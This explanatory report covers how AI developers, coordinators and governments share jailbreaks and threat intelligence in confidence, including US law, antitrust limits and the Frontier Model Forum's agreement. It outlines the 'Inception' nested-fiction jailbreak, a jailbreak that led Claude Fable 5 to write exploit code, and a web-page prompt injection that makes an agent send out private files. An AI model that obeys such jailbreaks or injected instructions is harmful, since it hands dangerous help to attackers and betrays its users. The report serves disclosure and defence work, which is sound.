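# Confidential channels for sharing AI threat intelligence and safety incidents

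## What confidential sharing and incident reporting are

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, do not publish everything they learn about their models and systems. For example, they may find a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, or traces of an intruder on their servers. They share some of these findings in confidence with other developers, a security body or a government, and they are legally required to report some to an authority. The main channels built for AI began operating only in 2025 or later. Most of their vocabulary comes from cybersecurity, which has had similar channels for decades.

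### A jailbreak that worked on eight services

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The researcher David Kuzsmar reported one, called "Inception", that worked with almost identical wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside it where the model behaves as though it had no safety rules. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), rates the jailbreak's severity as low on its own, but the risk as higher because so many systems share the weakness.

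Someone who finds a jailbreak like this can publish it, say nothing, or tell a limited circle.

Publishing a working attack gives it to everyone before any company has had time to fix its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that attackers could use a powerful jailbreak to extract dangerous information from a model until the developer patches it. In this case, a single post would have exposed eight services. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that many jailbreaks still end up on social media, partly because even experienced researchers often do not know where else to send them.

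Sharing threat information can create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads, for example to people who would misuse it. The size of the hazard depends on who receives the information and when. A prompt that helps an attacker also helps engineers test the safeguards they maintain, and it becomes much less dangerous once every affected company has a fix in place. Companies therefore share some material only with each other. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large developers, mentions collections of jailbreaks that members have exchanged and plans for tools "too sensitive to release publicly".

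Staying silent avoids the hazard but leaves the flaw in place, and others may already know of it. Research by one of the two essayists found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many kinds of harmful request) in two of four frontier models. The jailbreaks combined simple public techniques, which an attacker can also combine.

Sometimes the finder of a flaw tells one company and the others never hear about it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover even flaws it has already fixed, and it is unclear from either company's terms whether the finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude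 jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The two writers hunt for jailbreaks themselves. Google disagrees with them, arguing that such flaws need long-term work across several disciplines, which a disclosure program would not supply. There has been some progress. After the US government intervened over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. The channel requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets finders tell other affected companies.

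Only a limited group learned of Kuzsmar's finding before it was published. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has received reports of software flaws since 1988. It tells the affected companies, gives them time to fix the flaws and then publishes a notice. It notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI of the jailbreak on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' warning and X 17. The notice describes the idea behind the jailbreak but doesn't include a usable prompt. It includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw.

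A finder who works without a coordinator has to do all this alone. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a responsible researcher might want to warn a dozen organizations, and that filling in all the forms could take a day or more. Their system, FLARE-AI, prepares one report for every affected developer, coordinator and database. When they released it in July 2026, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it directly.

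### Sharing, reporting and response

A jailbreak is a weakness in a model. Developers also exchange threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how they do it, and which signs others can use to recognize the attack. If a company catches a group of accounts using Inception to write phishing emails, the internet addresses and habits of those accounts are threat intelligence, and a second company can search its own logs for them. If a filter had blocked the emails just before the users received them, the incident would be a near miss, which is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

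The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) addresses which channel such information belongs in. The Forum argues that people use the three terms in the title interchangeably and so build mechanisms that suit none of the three purposes.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
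|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the situation |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving the authority awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the damage |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

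A developer that sends the Inception jailbreak to its competitors so that they can test their models is sharing information voluntarily, and it expects them to do the same. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a definition, usually one set by law. For example, if someone uses the jailbreak to cause a listed harm, the developer must notify a named authority. In incident response, engineers block the prompt and trace what the attackers obtained. Outside lawyers, forensic consultants or a government agency join them in serious cases.

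The Frontier Model Forum says that near misses often fall below the threshold for a formal report and that voluntary sharing generally suits them better. It argues that broad definitions would overwhelm the authority with trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings at all. That may be right, but the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, and narrow definitions spare them work and exposure. An authority will hear of a near miss below the threshold only if the company decides to mention it. The Forum does not fill that gap itself. In its slides for a workshop two days later at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it notes that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

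Information sharing and incident reporting are hardest to tell apart when a company talks to a government. The brief counts it as information sharing when a developer voluntarily briefs an agency on a new capability or on early results from red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its flaws. But if the briefing describes an event that the law requires companies to report, it also shows the agency that the company knew of the event and when it found out. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, it may already have started. The Frontier Model Forum warns against designing sharing arrangements that trigger reporting duties, because companies would respond by sharing less. This is a prediction about how rational companies would behave, and the Forum cites no case in which it happened.

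A voluntary tip can have large effects. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes how Amazon called US officials on a Thursday night in June 2026 to report a jailbreak that had given it access to parts of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Axios' sources, those parts posed a national security threat. At least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning. By Friday night Fable, the newly released general-use version of Mythos, was offline. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. In the Forum's terms, Amazon's call was closest to information sharing because no law required it, but the outcome was the kind that companies fear from a regulator.

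Some proposals combine voluntary and mandatory channels. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a clearinghouse for evidence of dual-use capabilities, which can serve both defense and attack. People who found such evidence would send it to a coordinator through mandatory routes, voluntary routes or both, and the coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to defenders in government and industry. A coordinator that received both kinds of report would need clear rules on whether it could use companies' voluntary reports to enforce the mandatory reporting requirements.

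### How an ISAC passes on a warning

The oldest model for ongoing exchange of threat information within an industry is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member body that collects this information and passes it on. The US government began to encourage ISACs in 1998, and the financial industry founded its own a year later. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center takes reports of flaws from anyone who finds them and brings them to the companies that can fix them, while an ISAC circulates warnings among members who face the same attackers.

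Suppose a bank discovers malicious software on an employee's computer. Its security staff send the ISAC a digital fingerprint of the file, the internet address that the software contacted and a short account of how it got in. They may use a members-only website or an automatic feed, and many centers let them leave out the bank's name. Analysts at the center check the submission and remove anything else that would identify the bank, such as server or employee names. They then compare it with reports from other members, security firms and government agencies. The same address in reports from four banks suggests a campaign, even if each report might have meant little on its own.

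The analysts write an alert that explains what the attack looks like and what to do about it, and they send it to the members without naming the bank. A second bank blocks the address at its firewall and searches its past traffic for it. If it finds a match, it tells the center, and the analysts issue a fuller alert. This alert can also help the first bank, since the second bank may have seen a stage of the attack that the first did not.

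Each alert also needs a rule about how far it may travel. For this, ISACs and most other security bodies use the Traffic Light Protocol. A British government center for infrastructure security devised it in 1999, and SecurityWeek dates the current version, 2.0, to August 2022. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines it as a set of four labels by which a source tells recipients the limits of onward sharing:

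- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. A person who hears the information in a meeting may not take it back to colleagues.
- TLP:AMBER lets recipients pass the information to people in their own organization and its clients who need to know it. A stricter variant, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN lets it circulate within the recipients' wider community, such as other security teams, but not in public.
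- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The sender picks the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than it allows has to ask the sender first. For the bank's alert, the center might choose green for the address to block and amber for the account of how the attackers got in, because other criminals could copy the method. The labels are a convention and have no legal force of their own. Unless a membership contract adds a penalty, recipients follow them mostly because nobody may send them anything again if they don't.

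### Four things that "confidential" can mean

People who call a channel confidential may be promising any of four protections, and a channel can offer one without the others.

A channel may hide the source of a report. Hundreds of people may read the ISAC alert, but they do not learn which bank was attacked. The Chatham House Rule similarly lets meeting participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Removing a name offers less protection in a small group, such as half a dozen frontier developers, than among several thousand banks, because a description of the model may be enough to identify the company.

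Access to the content may be restricted to certain people through Traffic Light Protocol labels, non-disclosure agreements, or a period of secrecy before a coordinator publishes. Restricting the content is independent of hiding the source. For example, the notice about Inception names its source, Kuzsmar, and lists the affected companies, but withholds the prompt.

A confidential channel may let recipients see information and know its source, but allow them to use it only for agreed purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among its members lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. A company that learns of a competitor's weakness can test its own models for it, but none of the permitted uses would cover mentioning it in an advertisement. Restrictions on use matter even more when the recipient is a regulator, because the agency may use what a company tells it as evidence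 for a penalty.

Finally, the record may be exempt from public-records requests. In the US, the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state counterparts let anyone request documents an agency holds, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. These laws do not cover a message between two companies until one of them forwards it to an agency. The agency could then have to release even a briefing marked red under the Traffic Light Protocol if no exemption covers it. An exemption lets the agency refuse a public request, but it does not by itself stop the agency from acting on what it has read, or a court from ordering the company to produce the same document in a lawsuit.

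## The US legal protection for companies that share threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) is the main US law on the voluntary exchange of threat information. Before Congress passed it, company lawyers had good reasons to advise against sharing. A company that shared its server logs risked a privacy lawsuit, and competitors that exchanged information risked an antitrust case. An agency that received information might have to publish it or might use it in an enforcement action. The act removes much of this risk, but only for two categories of information and only when the purpose is to protect computer systems. It has lapsed twice, and the current extension expires on 11 December 2026.

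### What the act permits and protects

The two categories are cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Section 650 of title 6 of the US Code now defines both, and the act's definitions refer to that section in the text GovInfo publishes.

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" something on a statutory list. The list includes malicious reconnaissance, security vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, tricks that get a legitimate user to let an attacker in, and the channels through which attackers control infected machines. It also includes the harm an incident caused and any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it. A defensive measure is an action, signature, technique or device, such as a firewall rule, that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes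 measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent.

A company may share either category with another company, an ISAC or the federal government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Several protections follow.

The liability shield requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against a private company for sharing or receiving threat information. It doesn't cover the breach itself, so if a bank loses its customers' data, they can still sue it for poor security, but not for telling other banks how the thieves got in. When a company shares information with the federal government, the shield generally applies only if the information goes through a process that the Department of Homeland Security runs. A company that emails the FBI instead usually loses this protection but keeps the act's others.

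The antitrust exemption allows private companies to exchange indicators and defensive measures and to help each other against a threat. It does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

Indicators and defensive measures that a company gives the government under the act are exempt from federal and state public-records requests, and agencies have no discretion to release them. Sharing them doesn't waive trade secret protection.

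Federal, state and local governments also may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, although agencies may draw on it when they write security rules for information systems. The word "lawful" leaves room for dispute if an attacker got in because the company violated a security rule. The limit applies only to the shared information, not to the underlying facts, so a regulator that learns the same facts from a mandatory report or a subpoena can act on them.

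In return, before it shares an indicator, the company must check for and remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that does not relate directly to the threat, or use a tool that does so automatically. In a phishing email, for example, the company would normally remove the name of the employee who received it but could keep the sender's address. The duty is fairly lenient because it covers only what the company knows when it shares the indicator.

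### A network address, a jailbreak and a biological weapon

An attacker's network address easily fits the definition. It identifies a control channel if malicious software contacts it for instructions, or reconnaissance if someone uses it to probe a developer's servers. The address may point to a particular person, but it can stay in the message because it relates directly to the threat. Addresses of accounts that use a chatbot to write phishing emails should also qualify, because phishing is an attempt to get into other people's systems.

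It is doubtful whether the statute covers a jailbreak prompt. Such a prompt sounds like a method of defeating a security control, but the statute defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. A model's refusal training mostly protects people outside the system from what the model might produce. Someone can use the Inception jailbreak to obtain forbidden text without stealing or altering anything on the developer's servers. A developer could argue that a system has lost its integrity when it no longer behaves as designed. However, federal information security law describes integrity as protection against improper modification or destruction of information, and a prompt does not change the model's weights.

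The definition of a cybersecurity threat is a second obstacle, because it excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Jailbreaking a chatbot from an ordinary account may violate nothing except the provider's terms.

Whether the act covers a prompt therefore depends largely on what the prompt achieves. A prompt hidden in a web page that makes an AI agent send its user's private files to a stranger fits the act well, because it defeats a control on confidentiality. A prompt that gets a model to write working attack code is less clear. It doesn't harm the developer's systems, but it could count as an attribute of the threat to someone else's. A prompt that yields only instructions for a poison fits badly. Developers who exchange a mixed collection of jailbreaks can't assume that the act covers all of it. They also can't assume that it covers every filter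 they build in response, since a filter is a defensive measure only if it blocks a cybersecurity threat or vulnerability.

The act almost certainly doesn't protect sharing a finding that a model helps with a biological weapon. If a developer's own tests show that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, nobody has attacked an information system and none is in danger. The act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of purposes for which the government may use indicators it has already received. That doesn't make evidence about such weapons an indicator. Some related facts might still qualify, such as the address of an intruder who used stolen credentials to reach the model.

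Specialists disagree about how much AI threat information the act's definitions cover. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that they cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to update them, for instance to include the copying of models through their outputs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the act does not cover the current set of AI risks. Its authors work with an institute that gave input on a bill to fill the gap, so they have an interest in the gap being large. Daniel seems right about attacks on computers that happen to involve AI, but Just Security's reading is hard to dispute for biological weapons, or for a model that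 escapes its developer's control without attacking any computer.

### What antitrust law leaves uncertain

When a company shares something outside the act, which is not illegal in itself, ordinary law applies, including the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as those to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harms to competition against the benefits. Just Security points out that public safety is a weak defense under this test because only benefits to competition count.

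The most useful official guidance came before the act, in April 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and limited in kind, unlike current or future prices, output or business plans. They also cited an October 2000 letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to run an exchange of real-time attack data. The department did not intend to challenge the plan as long as participants kept to physical and cyber security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

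The statement did not reduce liability under privacy laws, as Braverman (2014) noted in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. It described how two federal agencies would use their powers, and it could not stop claims under state law or suits by private plaintiffs, who can win triple damages. Congress passed the 2015 sharing act 20 months after the statement.

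Under the 2014 reasoning, rivals can exchange an attacker's address with little risk, even without the act's protection. Sharing a jailbreak is probably safe too, because it is technical information, although it also reveals a weakness in a competitor's product. Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to judge. For example, a developer might warn a rival that its unreleased model gives real help with a pathogen, and that it will hold the model back for two months while it builds better filters. The warning contains safety information, but it also discloses a release date and what the next product can do. Participants in the 2000 plan had agreed not to share information about future products. If the rival then delays its own model, a court might find that the two companies agreed to restrict output.

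Companies have little recent guidance on such cases. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000 and set out the analysis behind the 2014 statement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they are working on new ones, but as of August 2026 they had issued nothing on AI security. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official has since said enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

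It is difficult to tell how much sharing this uncertainty prevents. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect model copying. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that in-house lawyers hold them back from sharing. Lawfare argues that the perception that enforcers might act is enough to deter a cautious company. But most of this testimony comes from people who want the law changed, and commercial rivalry would also make companies reluctant to share. Just Security's long argument for legislation cites no instance of an enforcer pursuing AI developers for exchanging safety information.

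Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. The bill would let companies exchange information about six AI security risks without violating antitrust law, if they acted in good faith and for that purpose alone. The risks include substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so a company that relied on it would have to prove its good faith and its purpose in court.

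This bill would cover the biological-weapon finding, but would give it much less protection than the 2015 sharing act gives a network address. The exemption for sharing applies only to antitrust law. The bill offers no general protection from lawsuits and doesn't limit how regulators use a finding that a developer shares with them. Its public-records exemption covers only the notices that companies would have to send the Justice Department before coordinating a delay.

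The contentious part of the bill would let companies agree to postpone or limit a model's development or release to reduce one of the listed risks. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. These are serious objections to letting the largest developers agree to limit their own output, but they are much weaker against sharing test results or jailbreaks, which Congress could protect separately.

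### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress passed the 2015 sharing act with a ten-year term. It expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and the law that reopened the government on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before another spending law extended it to 30 September 2026. Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September, extended it to 11 December (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Information that companies shared while the act was in force keeps its protection after a lapse. Information shared during a gap has less certain protection, and a bill from Senator Gary Peters would have applied the liability protections retroactively to the shutdown period.

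A long renewal has support in both parties and from the Trump administration's senior cyber officials. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill, H.R. 8800, contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not. Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators on 1 November to keep the extension. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any long renewal to include a ban on government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to the past conduct of the agency CISA, and Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the act, which has the same initials. A change in the committee's leadership could make a long renewal easier in 2027, but the December deadline comes first. The administration's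 AI task force has discussed companies' legal worries about reporting attacks but has not adopted any new protection.

Before the September extension, industry groups and federal officials warned that a lapse could discourage companies from sharing and disrupt real-time exchange with the government (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). The evidence so far suggests a milder effect. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting or expanding. This is an informed impression rather than a count, and because he heads a group whose members had already committed to sharing, companies that decided not to begin would be hard for him to see. He noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the same year but attributed that to cuts in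 federal staff and funding, so comparing the number of government alerts before and after the lapse would exaggerate its effect.

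## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Six large AI developers share safety findings in confidence under an agreement they signed in March 2025 as members of the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers much that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably leaves out, such as jailbreaks that yield only dangerous text and evidence that a model can help with a biological weapon. But a private agreement can't give the companies the act's immunity from lawsuits, so ordinary antitrust and liability law applies when they share this material.

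### How the agreement came about

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023. Its mandate included setting up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety and risks. Reaching an agreement among the companies alone took 20 months. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year of that time working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protections they needed.

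Meanwhile, the Forum tried a simpler approach. It helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreak vulnerabilities published by Anthropic and threat intelligence reports published by OpenAI. These are the only exchanges for which it has named both the company and the subject. It has not disclosed whether the other companies heard before the public did. A private notice is much less useful after publication, when attackers can read the same material.

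Every member has signed the agreement, which is voluntary. Meserole (2026) calls it a "side agreement" in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee. Because the agreement is separate from membership, the Forum could let a company join the exchange without making it a member.

### Members and outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's members are its four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. Meserole counted the same six on 4 June 2026, and the Forum's *Publications* list, whose latest entry is from the end of July, includes no later announcement of a new member.

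SpaceXAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are outside the Forum, so a warning shared only through it does not reach them. The Inception jailbreak, for example, worked on eight services, five of which are run by Forum members. A member that had discovered it and used only this channel would have left the other three, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral AI, exposed.

The entry requirements make some of these gaps hard to close. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release, and it must support outside safety research and help fund the Forum for at least three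 years. These conditions are sensible for a body that promotes good practice but awkward for a warning system, because a developer with weak safety processes is unlikely to qualify and may need the warnings most.

Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four frontier models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that breaking those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months by then. FAR.AI did not examine the agreement, and Gemini might have done worse without it. But FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, made up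 entirely of defenses that some developers already use. If the weaker models lacked those defenses, the problem was a failure to adopt existing methods, and an agreement to share information doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

### What the companies may share

The agreement restricts sharing to three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 and still lists on its *FMF Information Sharing* page.

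*Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* are defects that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. A jailbreak is the standard example. The category also includes adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted material to a model's training data. Inception would clearly qualify, whether or not it harms a computer system.

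*Threats* concern attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or to manipulate them. If a group used stolen employee passwords to try to reach a developer's model weights, the developer could tell the other five which group it suspects, how the attempt worked and which internet addresses the group used. It is less clear whether this category covers criminals who use an ordinary paid account to write phishing emails, because they are using the model to attack other people rather than attacking the model itself. The developers may read the category more broadly in practice.

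*Capabilities of concern* are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as offensive hacking, acting autonomously, or helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, a developer might find that its unreleased model can guide a novice through a step in growing a pathogen that earlier models got wrong. The developer could then warn the others to test their next models for the same ability. This kind of warning is probably the most valuable, since it can arrive before anyone has released a dangerous model, but it is also the most commercially sensitive.

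The Frontier Model Forum argues that focusing on a small set of well-defined risks lets it bring together the teams that build the technical fixes and give them information they can use. But this narrow scope excludes many real harms. A developer that learned how its chatbot had encouraged a user's self-harm, or how fraudsters were cloning voices with its model, would have no obvious place to share the finding unless it involved one of the three categories.

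### What a recipient may do with the information

Members may apply what they receive only to nine uses, each of which the Forum ties to safety or security.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats, compile signs of compromise and profile attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust how it develops models for safety, for instance by generating training data that closes a known safety gap |
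| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance research on responsible development and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |
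| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect anomalous behavior, unauthorized access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

A company that receives jailbreaks from a competitor can therefore test its own models against them, train a filter on them and add them to the tests that each new version has to pass. If it learns that a rival's unreleased model has become much better at biology, it may prepare its own safety tests in response but must not bring forward a product launch.

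This limit on product decisions would be hard to police. The people who read the warning may also advise on release dates, and they can't forget what they have read. Some of the permitted uses are close to ordinary product development. Training data that teaches a model to handle dangerous chemistry questions safely may also improve its answers to harmless ones. The Forum has not explained who checks how members use the information or what happens to members that break the rules.

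None of the nine uses clearly allows a recipient to pass a finding on to a government, a customer or a company outside the Forum. "Compliance procedures" might cover legally required reports, but the description refers to a company's internal procedures. The limits apply to recipients, so a company can presumably share its own findings with anyone. This difference would have mattered in June 2026, when one member found a jailbreak in another member's model.

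### The path of one jailbreak

Nobody has published an account of a jailbreak that passed through the channel from discovery to fix. The best-documented case between two members led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, but the Forum's role in it, if any, is unknown.

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability, according to Anthropic (2026). The prompting method fits the agreement's vulnerability category, which covers ways of bypassing safeguards.

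Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (Hellard, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Anthropic could then have used the prompt to repair its filters. If either company had also sent the prompt through the Forum, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI could have tried it on their own models. Neither company has disclosed whether it did.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the finding with US officials. Hellard reports that Jassy raised broader concerns about frontier models and did not focus on Anthropic alone. Amazon told Axios that it doesn't share the details of such discussions. Amazon had found the jailbreak itself, so it needed no permission under the use limits. Other companies also called officials, and if any of them had learned of the jailbreak through the Forum, its call would have fallen outside the nine published uses.

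On Friday 12 June the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials cited a national security threat but gave no further details. Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. Anthropic found in testing that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

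Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak added little. Still, if its tests were right, they should have affected how urgently anyone acted, but they came after the shutdown. An exchange among developers suits this kind of comparison because each company can quickly run a prompt on its own models and report the result. The comparison would have had to happen within about a day to influence the government's decision. Kimi's result also shows the limits of a six-member group, since its developer is outside the Forum.

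Outsiders cannot tell whether the channel could work that fast. The Forum has not published the agreement's text, the number of exchanges or members' response times. It calls the agreement voluntary and has not mentioned any duty to share, so a member can apparently withhold a serious finding without breaking any rule. Outsiders also don't know whether the Forum's staff read what the companies send, or whether a recipient learns which company sent it.

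The Fable case also showed that companies and officials had no common way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic afterwards drafted a severity scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, a program that gives selected organizations access to Mythos for defensive security work. The draft considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can find it. On the last measure, a jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores lower than a public one, which is reasonable only as long as nobody else discovers the same method.

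In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system is modeled on the scale security teams use for software flaws and grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale could help members decide which findings to send at once and which can wait for a regular exchange. It doesn't settle who assigns the grade when the finder and the model's developer disagree, and the developer has reason to prefer a low one.

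### The first year, as the Forum describes it

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had successfully shared information under the agreement. Its *Progress Update* lists security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. A repository is more useful than a single prompt because a company can run the whole collection automatically against each new version of a model to check whether an old weakness has returned. The Forum gave no example of a shared capability finding, although that category could provide the earliest warning.

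The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, requests that could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For example, a hospital's security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software. The guidance covers how models should answer such requests on cyber and biological topics, and it comes with evaluation datasets that developers can use to check whether their models follow it. Companies have good reason to keep such datasets private, because an attacker could use them to learn which phrasings get an answer and which get a refusal.

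By May the Forum was calling the first year's results "promising" and saying that shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms. It did not name any of the improvements or say how many firms had made them.

All of this information comes from the body that runs the scheme, which is funded by the companies that use it. That is no reason to think the account is false. The members include direct competitors, who would be unlikely to maintain an elaborate legal and technical system for a year if nobody used it. But the published evidence doesn't show how much the channel accomplishes. It could lead to fixes for serious flaws every week, or it could carry only a few files of old jailbreaks each quarter.

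The Forum could narrow this range by publishing aggregate figures, without creating an information hazard. An attacker gains nothing from learning that members exchanged, say, 40 jailbreaks in a year, or that half of them had a fix within ten days. The CERT Coordination Center published the date on which it warned each company about Inception, and withheld only the usable prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the Forum's channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Publishing such figures might embarrass the members but would do them little other harm.

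### Plans to admit others

The Forum intends to pilot the exchange with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to build channels to governments where they are needed, distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish, and make its practices compatible with incident reporting systems. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and it has not announced an outside participant.

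Each new recipient raises the chance of a leak, and some developers outside the agreement would be even harder to include. DeepSeek, for example, would have benefited from an early warning about Inception, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused it of secretly copying their models and would be unlikely to send it details of how they detect copying. The Forum could address this by letting a company receive some categories of information and not others, but it has not proposed doing so.

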